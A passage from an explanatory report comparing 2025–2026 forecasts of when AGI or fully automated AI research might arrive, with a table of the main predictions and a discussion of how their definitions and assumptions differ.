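*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and people with good forecasting records ("superforecasters"), gives much later dates. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

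| Forecast | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Erdil, April 2025 | AI that can do all remote work | Median of about 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

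Part of the 23-year gap between the first and last rows comes from differing definitions. An AI could replace AI researchers without being able to do a lawyer's or a manager's job. AI Futures, which made the first forecast, has a separate milestone for AGI, which it defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The forecasts also imply very different waits. If automating AI research required three more components that took an average of one year each to find, parallel searches would have about a 31% chance of finding them all by the end of 2027. A 2027 forecast makes sense mainly if automated research needs few or no new components. The automated researchers could then look for whatever AGI still lacked. For a 2050 forecast, three components would have to take an average of about eight years each in sequence or 13 years each in parallel. Both are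 longer than any of the gaps between the battery's discoveries. Slow improvement across many occupations could also lead to 2050 without any missing component.

The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report, so its next survey may give earlier dates. Forecasts have changed quickly in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found that several well-known forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland's median forecast for an Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 within about three months.
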